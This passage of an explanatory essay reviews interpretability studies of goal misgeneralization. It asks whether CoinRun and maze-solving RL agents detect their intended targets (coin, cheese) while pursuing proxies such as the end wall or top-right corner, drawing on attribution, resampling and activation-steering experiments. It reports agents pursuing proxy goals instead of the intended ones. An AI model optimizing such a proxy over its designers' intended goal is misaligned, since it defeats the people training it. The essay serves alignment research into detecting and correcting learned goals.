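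To test the idea, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's eight main features were interpretable, based on whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its attribution made sense. The scores averaged 20% with 100 training levels and about 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unseen levels the networks completed rose from about 63% to 99%. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps each level would take, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

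The scoring was subjective. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

If it is right, though, it has an awkward consequence for the coin that they do not mention. CoinRun puts buzzsaws and enemies in many different surroundings, so a network has to learn to recognize them in all of them, but the coin is always at the end of the level, beside a wall. The buzzsaw feature should therefore carry over to new surroundings better than the coin feature does, even though both look equally clean on ordinary levels.

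The network's depth may also affect how easy it is to find a coin feature. Hilton and colleagues say that using five convolutional layers instead of twelve made the biggest difference to how easily they could interpret the network, because it concentrated the object features in one layer. In a deeper network, these features were spread over several layers and mixed with others. Failing to find a clean coin feature in a standard, deeper agent would therefore be weaker evidence that the agent doesn't detect the coin than the same failure in theirs.

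### The same tools on moved coins

In 2021, a year before their paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues published an account of the CoinRun experiments. They saw that the coin feature seemed to conflict with an agent that runs past coins. One possible explanation was that Hilton's published network, which had trained for ten times as many steps as theirs, had learned the right goal. They tested this by running that network on levels with the coin moved, and it usually ran past the coin, as their own agents did.

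This is the most useful single result for the case because it shows the coin feature and the misgeneralization in the same network. An agent's network can have a feature that researchers label "coin" and that raises the value estimate in training, and the agent can still run past the coin. It was still unclear what had happened to the feature.

They first computed attributions on moved-coin levels. The coin had received positive attribution for the critic's output on ordinary levels, but on these levels it generally received none. They then repeated the factorization using frames from the moved-coin levels and looked at which patches activated the new features most strongly. One feature had clearly picked out coins on ordinary levels, but now coins appeared in several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws and sometimes with coloured ground. No feature seemed to respond to coins regardless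 of their surroundings. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but the team couldn't tell how, and they called the results "somewhat inconclusive".

The researchers thought a simpler check gave a clearer answer. They followed the value estimate through one episode on a level where the coin had been moved, and compared its changes with what was on the screen. The estimate plausibly, though not certainly, reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly when the character was about to reach the wall at the far right. One episode can't establish the size of either effect, but the direction fits better with a critic that assigns the wall positive value than with one that adds 3 points for a coin and subtracts 1 for a wall. The researchers concluded that the critic and the actor had both learned to favour the proxy over the coin.

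In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues addressed the same question by mapping how each pixel influenced their own agent's critic. For each frame, they computed the slope of the value estimate with respect to every pixel, averaged it over the colour channels and blurred the result. The end wall strongly influenced the estimate on both ordinary and moved-coin levels. The coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws occasionally did too.

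The signs of these influences were hard to interpret, as Hilton and colleagues had also found. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of the influence. They concluded that the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin "might nevertheless also be somewhat important".

The scaling of the maps is another reason for that caution. They divided each map by its own largest value, so a map shows which parts of one frame matter more than others, but not whether a coin matters more in one frame than in another. When the wall dominates the map, a coin can look faint even if its influence is the same as in a frame where it stands out. The maps also measure sensitivity to small changes in pixels, so they can miss an effect that has levelled off, like the coin's in the toy case. Comparing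 average value estimates with and without a coin avoids these problems, and in that comparison the coin made no discernible difference.

### Hilton's reply

In a comment on the 2021 analysis, Hilton accepted its main claim, that the agent pursues the end of the level rather than the coin. But he objected to the attempt to find out what the network was doing with the coin.

He pointed out that the two sets of levels differed in more than the coin's position. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version. According to the suite's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the newer game leaves out the velocity squares, which makes it significantly harder.

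This difference affects the coin feature directly, since the white velocity square is one of the things that activates it. Procgen levels lack the square, so the feature loses part of its usual input. The network also has no memory, so without the square it can't tell how fast the character is moving, and its value estimates may change for reasons unrelated to coins. Hilton noted that his team had released networks and interfaces for both versions, so someone could repeat the analysis without this confusion. Procgen also has a setting that paints the velocity back in for certain games.

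Another problem was that Koch, Langosco and colleagues had used the moved-coin levels both to find the features and to measure their attributions. NMF on attributions picks out whatever matters most to the critic. If the coin mattered less on those levels, NMF might not select the coin feature, even if the feature still responded to every coin. Hilton suggested keeping the features found on ordinary levels and measuring their attributions on the moved-coin levels.

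He also warned against reading too much into the example patches. They show only the cases where a feature responds most strongly, so a feature that depends only slightly on coins may still have coins in most of its examples. In his own work, he had seen a feature whose example patches all contained buzzsaws, although the network often used it for platforms without buzzsaws.

The warning weakens the finding that coins appear in several mixed features, because some of these features may have little to do with coins. It also applies to the original coin label. A feature whose strongest examples contain coins can still respond to other things, as the velocity square demonstrates. The false alarm is better evidence here than the patches, because Hilton and colleagues found it by investigating an error in the value estimate, not by looking at the frames that activated the feature most.

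### A quiet detector or a disregarded one

Hilton also considered what it would mean if the coin's attribution really did fall. An attribution is an activation multiplied by an average slope. The activation depends on the layers before the chosen one, and the slope depends on the layers after it. So the coin's attribution can fall because the feature responds less to a moved coin, or because later layers give the same response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

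Whether the agent perceives the coin depends on whether the feature still responds when the coin is away from the wall. If it stops responding, the network had only ever detected something like the end of a level with a coin in it. If it keeps responding but later layers don't use it, the network does detect the coin. An attribution map looks the same in both cases.

Another toy case makes this concrete. Suppose that later layers count a coin only when there is also a wall, so that

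F(c, w) = 0.80 + 0.10 · c · w.

When the coin is beside the wall, both activations are 1 and the estimate is 0.90. Integrated gradients splits the extra 0.10 equally between the two activations. The table compares this case with two possible networks on a level where the coin lies on a ledge and no wall is in view.

| Situation | Coin activation c | Wall activation w | Value estimate | Attribution to the coin |
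|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the wall | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Coin on a ledge, detector quiet | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Coin on a ledge, detector working | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The ledge cases differ only in the coin activation, which nobody in this exchange reported. Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported attributions, example patches and value estimates, but all of these can be the same whether or not the detector responds.

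Either result is plausible. The layer sizes that Hilton and colleagues list imply that each position in the third convolutional layer receives information from a 24 by 24 pixel window of the 64 by 64 image. A wall right beside the coin falls within that window, so the coin feature could depend on it. The wall was always there in training, so nothing would have corrected that dependence. The false alarm fits this possibility, since the yellow-brown shape that caused it was also next to a wall.

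The later layers give a reason to expect the opposite. After two more convolutional layers, the network passes its activations to fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position on the screen. In the scene where an agent jumps at the end wall with the coin behind it, the coin is in the left half of the screen, where coins never appeared in training. This network would therefore not have been trained to respond to a coin signal from there, so even a perfect detector might have no sensible effect on the outputs. This can't explain why an agent runs past a coin that is still ahead of it, in the right half, where coins did appear in training.

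A simple experiment would separate the two explanations. A researcher would take the published network and the original CoinRun, with the velocity squares in place, and use the coin feature found on ordinary levels. They would then make pairs of frames identical except for a coin in one, some with the coin beside the end wall and others with it on a ledge. For each pair, they would record how much the coin changed the feature's activation, the value estimate and the action probabilities. If the coin raised the activation as much on the ledge as at the wall but hardly changed the outputs, the network would be detecting the coin and disregarding it. If the activation hardly rose on the ledge, this feature would not be detecting moved coins, and the researcher would have to look for other features that do, as the buzzsaw edits suggest.

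To test the later layers separately, the researcher could also copy the activations that a coin produces beside the wall into the part of the layer that corresponds to an empty ledge in another frame. The later layers would then receive a full-strength coin signal away from the end of the level. If the value estimate rose, that would mean these layers can use such a signal and the weakness is in the detector. If nothing changed, the later layers would be disregarding the signal.

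The evidence so far best supports an intermediate position. Hilton's network detects the coin where it appeared in training, and its critic uses the coin there. The coin's effect weakens away from the wall, and no one has traced this weakening to a particular part of the network. This is compatible with the results of Trinh and colleagues, whose helper needed information about coins in the middle of levels and had access only to a late layer of a different agent. A coin signal that was weak in those places, or that the middle layers failed to pass on, would have been of little use to the helper.

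## The case that the maze agent detects the cheese and goes elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes leaves it for the corner. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around while they watched the network's channels, and found eleven whose activity moved with it, even to places where the cheese never appeared in training. No one has made a comparable record of whether the coin feature in Hilton's CoinRun network still responds when the coin lies away from the wall.

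The maze agent's training gives good reason to expect that it detects the cheese. The cheese could be on any open square in the corner region, so an agent that merely went to the region would often have missed it. A member of the team made this point in the comments on the blog post where Mini and colleagues first described the work. Only the cheese's own pixels showed which square in the region earned the reward, whereas in CoinRun the wall was enough to locate the coin.

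The walls around the cheese also varied from maze to maze, whereas the coin was always beside the same kind of wall. A filter that recognized cheese therefore had to detect it against many backgrounds. Since a convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, a filter that learned to respond to cheese in one corner should also respond to it in the opposite corner.

This makes the maze an easier case than CoinRun. Finding a cheese detector in this agent can show that an agent may detect its target and still go elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the CoinRun agent has a coin detector.

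### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The channels are about halfway through the network. At that depth the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid over the image, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each grid position covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, found channel 55 first. Its activations are positive where the cheese is, usually around 0.6, and mostly negative elsewhere, around −0.2. When the team moved the cheese left in a maze editor, the positive patch moved left too. They then looked through all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven, including channel 55, that followed the cheese this way.

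Each convolution passes information only a short distance, so at these channels' depth in the network, a pixel in the middle of the image can affect only 100 of a channel's 256 positions. An activation therefore depends only on what lies within roughly eight maze squares of it. In a large maze, the activity at the cheese's position can't depend on a distant mouse, or on the maze's layout near the top-right corner when that corner is far away. The agent pursues cheese less often when the cheese is far from that corner, and later layers must produce most of this difference.

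Channel 55 meets the standard for detection because it is part of the network and responds to the cheese in many different mazes. But choosing channels by eye doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses them, or whether they also carry other information relevant to the agent's choices, such as the layout of nearby walls.

### Replacing activations with those from another maze

To test this, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces some of the network's activations with those from a different input. Their procedure had four steps:

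1. Take a maze A, and generate a maze B with different walls but with the cheese at the same coordinates.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A. When the computation reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the eleven channels with the values from B and leave the other 117 alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the action probabilities with the original ones for A.

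They then repeated the procedure with maze B, where the cheese was in a different place. If the eleven channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position, the first replacement should not change the agent's behaviour, and the second should make the agent act as if the cheese were where it is in maze B.

Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in maze B was in a different place from the cheese in maze A, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The position of the cheese in maze B therefore had a large effect, even though the image of maze A had not changed.

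The 11% means the channels carry slightly more information than the cheese's position. The 40% isn't the share of cases in which the agent went to the new position. An agent already heading for the corner may keep the same action when the cheese signal moves from one unattractive place to another. The other 117 channels were also still responding to maze A, and some may carry information about its cheese.

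A second measure gave weaker results. For each of 30 mazes, the team measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities at each open square, and averaged the changes. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
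| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the eleven channels and makes little difference for the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the cheese channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is higher than either figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect stronger results if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have picked channels that influence the agent's actions unusually strongly, so any disturbance to them has a larger effect.

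The averages are small partly because the agent has no real choice at most squares. A full 25-by-25 maze has 337 open squares, most of them in corridors. If resampling shifted 80 percentage points of probability at five of these squares, the average change would be about 1.2 percentage points, yet the agent might end up somewhere different. The decision-square measure is therefore better for judging the effect on the agent's route, though the average better shows how cleanly the channels isolate the cheese.

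### When the signal comes from far away

The most informative result comes from varying where the cheese was in the maze that supplied the replacement activations. Mini and colleagues show examples with the cheese at the top right and at the bottom right of that maze. The agent went to the cheese's position when it was at the top right, but in most of the bottom-right examples it still went to the top-right corner.

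The activations in the second case came from a real maze with cheese at the bottom right, so the later layers received the values these channels normally have when the cheese is there. If the agent still goes to the corner, the signal is present in these channels, but the later layers give it too little weight to determine the route.

This resembles the proposed test of copying a coin's activations onto an empty ledge in the CoinRun network. In the maze, later layers use a cheese signal near the corner but often ignore one far from it.

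One weakness of these examples is that other parts of the network may still have been responding to the cheese in the original maze while the eleven channels placed it at the bottom right. The agent might have gone to the corner because the two signals conflicted. But the agent also often fails to reach real cheese at the bottom right, which creates no such conflict. *Localizing goal misgeneralization*, a later project on the same network, put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 15-by-15 mazes, and the unmodified agent reached it in only about 40% of them.

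The case would be stronger if researchers found that the eleven channels respond just as strongly to the cheese when the agent leaves it as when the agent takes it, in mazes matched for the cheese's position and nearby walls. A faint signal could not then explain why the agent left the cheese.

### Steering the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They chose a place in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations and the network's weights unchanged. The agent often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

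The team chose the value of 5.5 by trying a range of strengths on one maze. It is about nine times what channel 55 normally has at the cheese, so the edit shows what the later layers can do with an exaggerated signal, which may differ from what they do with an ordinary one. Even at this strength, some places were hard to reach. One of the team estimated offhand that edits to about eleven activations would succeed around half the time for the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for the bottom right.

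To measure this more carefully, they removed the cheese and calculated how readily the agent would walk to each square. If the shortest path to a square has t steps, and the agent takes the correct action at step i with probability πᵢ, the *normalized path probability* is

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t).

The measure is a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths can be compared. Over all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695. Small differences per step compound over a path. On a ten-step path, the agent walks straight to the end about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and about 2.6% of the time at 0.695.

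The edit to all eleven channels is also the more realistic of the two. Its value of +1.0 is much closer to channel 55's normal 0.6, so the steering is less likely to depend entirely on extreme values.

Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. This is likely, but part of the gap could arise because the edit imitates cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity in each of the eleven channels, while the edit changes only one position per channel. Resampling the eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the chosen square would give them the full pattern, and any remaining gap would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

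Grietzer also tried the opposite edit, setting all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened the agent's tendency to seek the cheese and had no other effect that he noticed. One would expect a small effect if ten or more other channels carry much the same information.

These edits show that the agent uses its cheese signal. As with real cheese, the agent sometimes ignores an artificial signal, and it does so more often when the signal is far from its usual route to the corner.

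### The cheese vector

Before finding channel 55, the team tried a cruder edit that required no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without it. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese and called the result, a list of 32,768 numbers, the *cheese vector*. Then they subtracted this vector from the agent's activations at every step as it moved through the maze with the cheese present.

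At the starting square, the subtraction necessarily gives the same activations as a maze without cheese. It may not do so at other squares, because the activations change when the mouse moves, but the edit still worked there. Across 100 mazes, it reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size in the same way made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing the network.

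Two findings count against the team's initial view that the vector was a general drive to seek cheese. Adding the vector, instead of subtracting it, did not make the agent seek cheese more. And a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general drive should not depend on where the cheese is.

Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from seeing cheese at a particular place. Adding it would then do little, because the network can already see the cheese there. To test this, the team compared the unmodified network in a maze without cheese to the network with the vector subtracted in the same maze with cheese. In some mazes, the agent's action probabilities were practically the same at every square, but in a few they differed. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector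 often has approximately the same effect as hiding the cheese.

The agreement is less surprising given how little information has spread by the middle of the network. The cheese and the mouse each mainly change the activations around them. When the two are far apart, the change due to the cheese hardly depends on the mouse's position, so subtracting it leaves almost exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The approximation should be worst in small mazes, where the mouse is always near the cheese, and the exception that Mini and colleagues illustrate is indeed a 5-by-5 maze.

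A reader of the blog post made a similar argument. Subtracting the cheese from the image itself would obviously make the agent behave as if there were no cheese. The subtraction should also work in later layers while the network is still decoding the image, and it would stop working at the layer where the network has begun to plan its moves. The cheese vector is therefore good evidence that the network's middle layers contain a cheese signal that the actor uses, but it is weak evidence of how the agent weighs that signal against the corner.

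### The top-right vector

Turner, who proposed and supervised the maze project, looked for a similar way to control the agent's attraction to the corner. Many mazes do not fill the whole image, and in some the corridors stop short of the image's top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent went to the top right more often when the highest reachable square was closer to that corner. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a corridor to the corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one.

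Adding this *top-right vector* drew the agent towards the corner, including in mazes where it had previously settled in a dead end further down. The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, but in one of these the agent seemed to tend to go up and then right, and did not quite reach the corner. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

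Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The two edits did not interfere with each other, so the cheese and the proxy seem to have at least partly separate effects on the network, as they would if later layers weighed one against the other.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network keeps track of a priority for going to the corner, and that the vector increases it. But the vector is the difference between pictures with and without an open corridor, so adding it may make the network respond as if the corridor were there. This would also explain why subtracting the vector fails, since most mazes have no such corridor to remove. Similarly, adding the cheese vector fails when the maze has cheese in it, because the cheese signal is already there. If this is right, the vectors change what the network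 registers in the image without directly changing how strongly the agent is drawn to the corner or the cheese.

### From the cheese's position to a direction

The corner seems to gain its influence when the network turns the position of the cheese into a movement. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a project from the ARENA training programme, examined the last convolutional layer, which is followed only by fully connected layers. The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the first step towards the cheese was up in one and right in the other. An activation that was the same in both mazes could not distinguish the two routes.

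The sum of channel 121's activations was much higher when the path to the cheese led up than when it led elsewhere. This held in rotated versions of the mazes and across random mazes. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for paths leading right, and other channels seemed to correspond to left, down or a pair of directions.

The high values in channel 55, halfway through the network, are at the cheese, while those in channel 121 are only around the mouse. Between these two layers, the network apparently converts information about where the cheese is into information about which way the mouse should go.

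To see what happens outside the trained region, the researcher then took 1,000 mazes with the cheese inside the region and 1,000 with the cheese outside it. In every maze, the mouse was at the decision square and the sum in channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was inside the trained region, a sum that high meant the path to it almost certainly led up. The table shows which route led up in each set of mazes and whether going up was the agent's most likely choice.

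| Situation at the decision square | Cheese inside the region | Cheese outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Up leads to the cheese, mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Up leads to the corner, mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Up leads to the cheese, mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Up leads to the corner, mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Inside the region, the channel pointed to the cheese rather than the corner, even though the two were close together. Outside it, the channel pointed to the corner in about 61% of cases. The mouse went up about 95% of the time either way. Channel 73 gave nearly identical results, pointing to the cheese in 98% of cases inside the region and 33% outside it.

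To check that channel 121 influences the agent, the researcher set it to zero in the 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The share of mazes in which the agent reached the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The agent newly reached the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes and no longer reached it in 3.5%. So a high value in the channel pushes the agent upwards, and in these mazes the push more often kept it from the cheese than helped it get there.

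The researcher acknowledges that some of the difference between the two sets of mazes could come from distance rather than from moving the cheese outside the trained region. When the cheese is in its usual region, the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, which may make the direction easier to compute. Channel 121 is also only one of many. In the original pair of mazes, setting the sixteen most important channels to zero changed the agent's probabilities considerably, but the agent still headed for the cheese.

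The last layers may instead treat channel 121 as the direction to the cheese, which the network gets wrong outside the trained region. The agent would then detect the cheese and try to reach it, but take the wrong route. The errors are too regular for this to be the whole explanation. A decision square usually has three exits, which lead to the cheese, to the corner and back towards the start. A network that was merely bad at finding routes should sometimes have pointed back towards the start. Yet none of the 2,000 cases had a high channel value when up led to neither the cheese nor the corner, although the start is at the bottom left, so the way back would seldom lead up.

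The researcher hypothesizes that many components push the agent towards either the cheese or the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. The agent may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later, with training ending before the earlier habit disappeared. This fits the results from the middle of the network, where the cheese signal remains intact wherever the team put the cheese. But no one has yet traced the path from channel 55 to channel 121, so it is unknown exactly where the corner starts to outweigh the cheese.

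### Agents with several targets

The maze has only one object for the agent to find, which may be why the maze network's cheese channels are so easy to recognize. Later work studied Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects a blue key, then a green key, then a red key and finally a gem. The Heist network was smaller than the maze network and had five convolutional layers. In the first layer, some channels specialized in a single object, such as the blue key or the gem. In the third and fourth layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but with different strengths.

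These differences in strength affected what the agent pursued. In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it still found its way around the maze. A linear probe on the third layer identified which object the agent needed next with 99.3% accuracy.

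The third layer of the Heist network clearly distinguished between objects, but a search for a channel that responded to only one object could have failed there while succeeding in the first layer. CoinRun also has several kinds of object that matter to the agent, so the lack of a channel that responds only to the coin in one layer would be weak evidence that the agent can't perceive it. But the Heist results come mainly from one network at one point in its training, and adding a constant to a whole layer produces activations that would rarely occur in normal play.

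### Belief or motive

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the comments on the post, a reader asked why they didn't think it encoded the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the agent's motives. If channel 55 encodes the belief, editing it deceives the agent about where the cheese is and leaves its motives unchanged.

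Two members of the team replied. One said that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the agent to a place, which is the cheese's position if there is cheese. By that definition, editing channel 55 edits the motivation because it changes part of this computation. He added that any motivation must break down into simple operations that do not look like motivation on their own. A part that only registers where the cheese is can therefore still belong to the motivation.

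The other reply relied on differences between the channels. Several of them track the cheese, but they seem to start computations that encourage the agent to pursue it under slightly different conditions. He described each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. If all the channels merely contributed to a single belief about the cheese's position, such different effects would be odd.

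The reader accepted that motives must reduce to simpler parts, but argued that the distinction still matters for control. Someone who can change only an agent's beliefs has to predict how it will act on them, which becomes unreliable when the agent is capable and makes complicated plans. Changing its values should allow more dependable control over a whole class of behaviour. The team member agreed, but said he was more interested in how training produces motivations than in controlling advanced systems this way.

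Most of the experiments suggest that the eleven channels carry information about where the cheese is, rather than a motive to reach it. When resampling gave these channels a signal from cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top-right corner, whereas a motive should have drawn it to the cheese. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, which is the expected result if the vector only repeated information the network already had. The activations at the cheese are also too local to reflect how attractive distant cheese is compared with the corner.

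The strength of the edits is some evidence that channel 55 carries a pull towards the cheese rather than a belief about its position. The team found that setting the channel far above its normal value steered the agent more effectively. If the channel encoded a belief about position, raising the value should have no further effect once the position was clear, whereas a pull could keep growing. But the artificial signal also had to compete with signals from the real cheese, or act without support from the other cheese channels, so the extra strength may only have made up for that.

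Behaviour in the maze cannot fully separate the two descriptions, because the agent uses the cheese's position only to go there. A belief about that position should be available for other purposes. One test would be to freeze the network up to the middle layer and retrain the rest to avoid the cheese. If the retrained layers used the same eleven channels to do this, the channels would be carrying a position that can be used either to approach the cheese or to avoid it. Another test would be to edit the channels and see whether the critic's estimate changed along with the actor's choices.

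Both descriptions assume that the network detects the cheese, but they differ over why the agent leaves it behind. If the channels carry a belief, the agent has the information it needs and later layers give it too little weight. If they are part of a motive, the motive is active but depends on conditions that distant cheese does not meet, such as being near the corner.

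## Whether removing or moving the target changes what the agent does

Researchers can partly test whether an agent perceives the target by removing or moving it and checking whether the agent acts differently. This doesn't require looking inside the network. If two frames are identical except for a coin, and the network gives them different action probabilities, only the coin's pixels can have caused the difference, so something in the network responded to them. If the probabilities are the same, the agent did not use the coin to choose its action in that frame, though the network may still have detected it.

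If moving or removing the target changes what an agent does, the agent is responding to something about the target, but that may be only its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in the 102 trials where the red line did not block the way. In training, seeing the line was the only way to tell where the reward was, so the agent must have been responding to the line, but it had learned to look mostly for yellow.

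Behaviour alone can sometimes be convincing evidence of perception. In a game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The game displays the keys the agent holds in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those displayed keys, which it could never pick up. It evidently responds to the picture of a key even when the picture is useless to it. The CoinRun agent does nothing as revealing with coins, so the evidence there consists of averages and counts.

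### The critic's estimate with and without a coin

In the most direct CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin's presence had no statistically significant effect at any stage.

Frames showing the end wall without a coin still received the high estimate, so the wall is enough to produce it. If the coin were responsible for the high estimate at the end of the level, those frames should have received roughly the same estimate as frames from mid-level.

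This doesn't rule out a coin signal that the wall makes superfluous. Let c and w again stand for the activations of a coin detector and a wall detector, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that

V = 0.80 + 0.10 · max(c, w).

Either object then raises the estimate to 0.90, so removing the coin from beside the wall changes nothing, but a coin in mid-level would raise the estimate by 0.10. A critic that required both objects, using c · w instead of max(c, w), would show an effect at the wall and none in mid-level. Langosco and colleagues found no significant effect in either place, which counts against both kinds of critic if the coin's effect is large.

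They could easily have missed a small effect in mid-level. A critic trained on ordinary levels would predict a reward ahead whether or not a coin was visible, so a visible coin would mainly indicate that the reward was near. Moving from 100 steps away to 10 raises the discounted value of the reward only from 9.05 to 9.90. The false alarm in Hilton's network raised the estimate by only 3 percentage points.

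The sample also limits how small an effect the test could detect. If the 950 images were spread evenly over, say, five stages, each stage would have 95 with a coin and 95 without. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages would then be about 0.28 standard deviations of the critic's estimate. That standard deviation may be large compared with a coin's effect, because frames from the same stage can vary a great deal in how dangerous they look. Comparing each frame with a copy that lacked only the coin would remove this variation, but the paper doesn't specify whether the images were paired this way.

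So the coin itself has little or no effect on this critic's value estimates. This finding concerns whether the critic uses the coin, not whether the network perceives it. Langosco and colleagues report no matching comparison for the network's other output, the actor's action probabilities, with and without a coin.

### A wall the character can run through

The critic's value estimate doesn't respond to the coin, but that doesn't settle whether the actor does, because the permeable-wall experiment shows that the actor doesn't simply move toward the states the critic rates highest. The estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, so an actor following it would have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases, the character kept going right.

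The actor never stayed at the wall or returned to it in 114 cases, which suggests that it rarely does either. If it did so 2.6% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no such cases.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic's proxy is the wall and the actor's is moving right. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come, and during training the wall was an excellent sign that it was close. The actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right was correct both before and after the wall appeared. It never learned what to do beyond the wall, because the level had always ended by then.

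The actor may still detect walls despite its behaviour at the wall, just as an agent that runs past a coin may still detect the coin. But the behaviour does show that an object can strongly affect the critic without changing the agent's course, so researchers need to test separately whether the actor and the critic use the coin.

The critic's result makes it somewhat less likely that the actor uses the coin, because signs that the end was near would have been more useful to the critic than to the actor during training. But determining whether the actor uses the coin requires separate evidence.

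### Coins collected in passing

For the actor, that evidence is mostly a count of the coins it collects on levels where the coin has been moved. The count needs a baseline, because an agent that couldn't perceive coins would still collect some by accident.

The standard agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than their invisible-coin baseline implied. If the baseline is right, the sight of the coin has some influence on where the character goes.

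It is hard to know how much to trust the comparison, partly because the paper doesn't specify whose movements the baseline used. Deaths may also distort it. The paper counts a case of goal misgeneralization only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, so an agent that misses the coin and dies on the way doesn't count. Suppose a coin-blind agent plays 100 levels, hits the coin in 60, dies without hitting it in 5 and reaches the end without it in 35. Its rate of goal misgeneralization is 35%. If the baseline included every level where the coin was missed, it would be 40%, and this agent would wrongly appear to miss the coin less often than a blind one. The paper doesn't explain how the baseline treated deaths, so we can't tell whether it has this flaw.

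A clean test would run the same network twice on the same levels, once normally and once with the coin's pixels erased from the image while the game still recorded contact with the coin. The agent would have the same movement habits in both runs, so a reliable difference in how often it reached the coin could only come from seeing it.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline from the earlier paper, as one of that paper's authors confirmed to them. Their baseline, an untrained policy that moves right at random, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, while the trained agent got it in 59.13%.

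Chance in the choice of levels can't explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n levels is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.22 percentage points for p = 0.5913 and n = 50,000. The paper gives the number of test levels for the trained agent but not for the baseline. If the baseline was also tested on 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, and the gap is more than eleven times that. Even with only 5,000 levels for the baseline, the gap would be nearly five standard errors. These standard errors account for variation between levels but not between training runs, because the results come from a single trained agent.

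The gap is therefore real for this agent, but its cause is another matter. Armstrong and colleagues put it down to better avoidance of hazards. To see how far this explanation goes, split the share of levels in which an agent gets the coin into two factors:

share = q · h,

where q is the share of levels in which the character survives as far as the coin, and h is the chance that it touches the coin once it gets there. If h is the same for both agents, the trained agent only needs a q that is 6.5% higher than the baseline's, because 59.13/55.50 is about 1.065. An agent trained for 200 million steps should easily manage that against a policy that moves at random, so avoiding hazards is more than enough to explain the gap.

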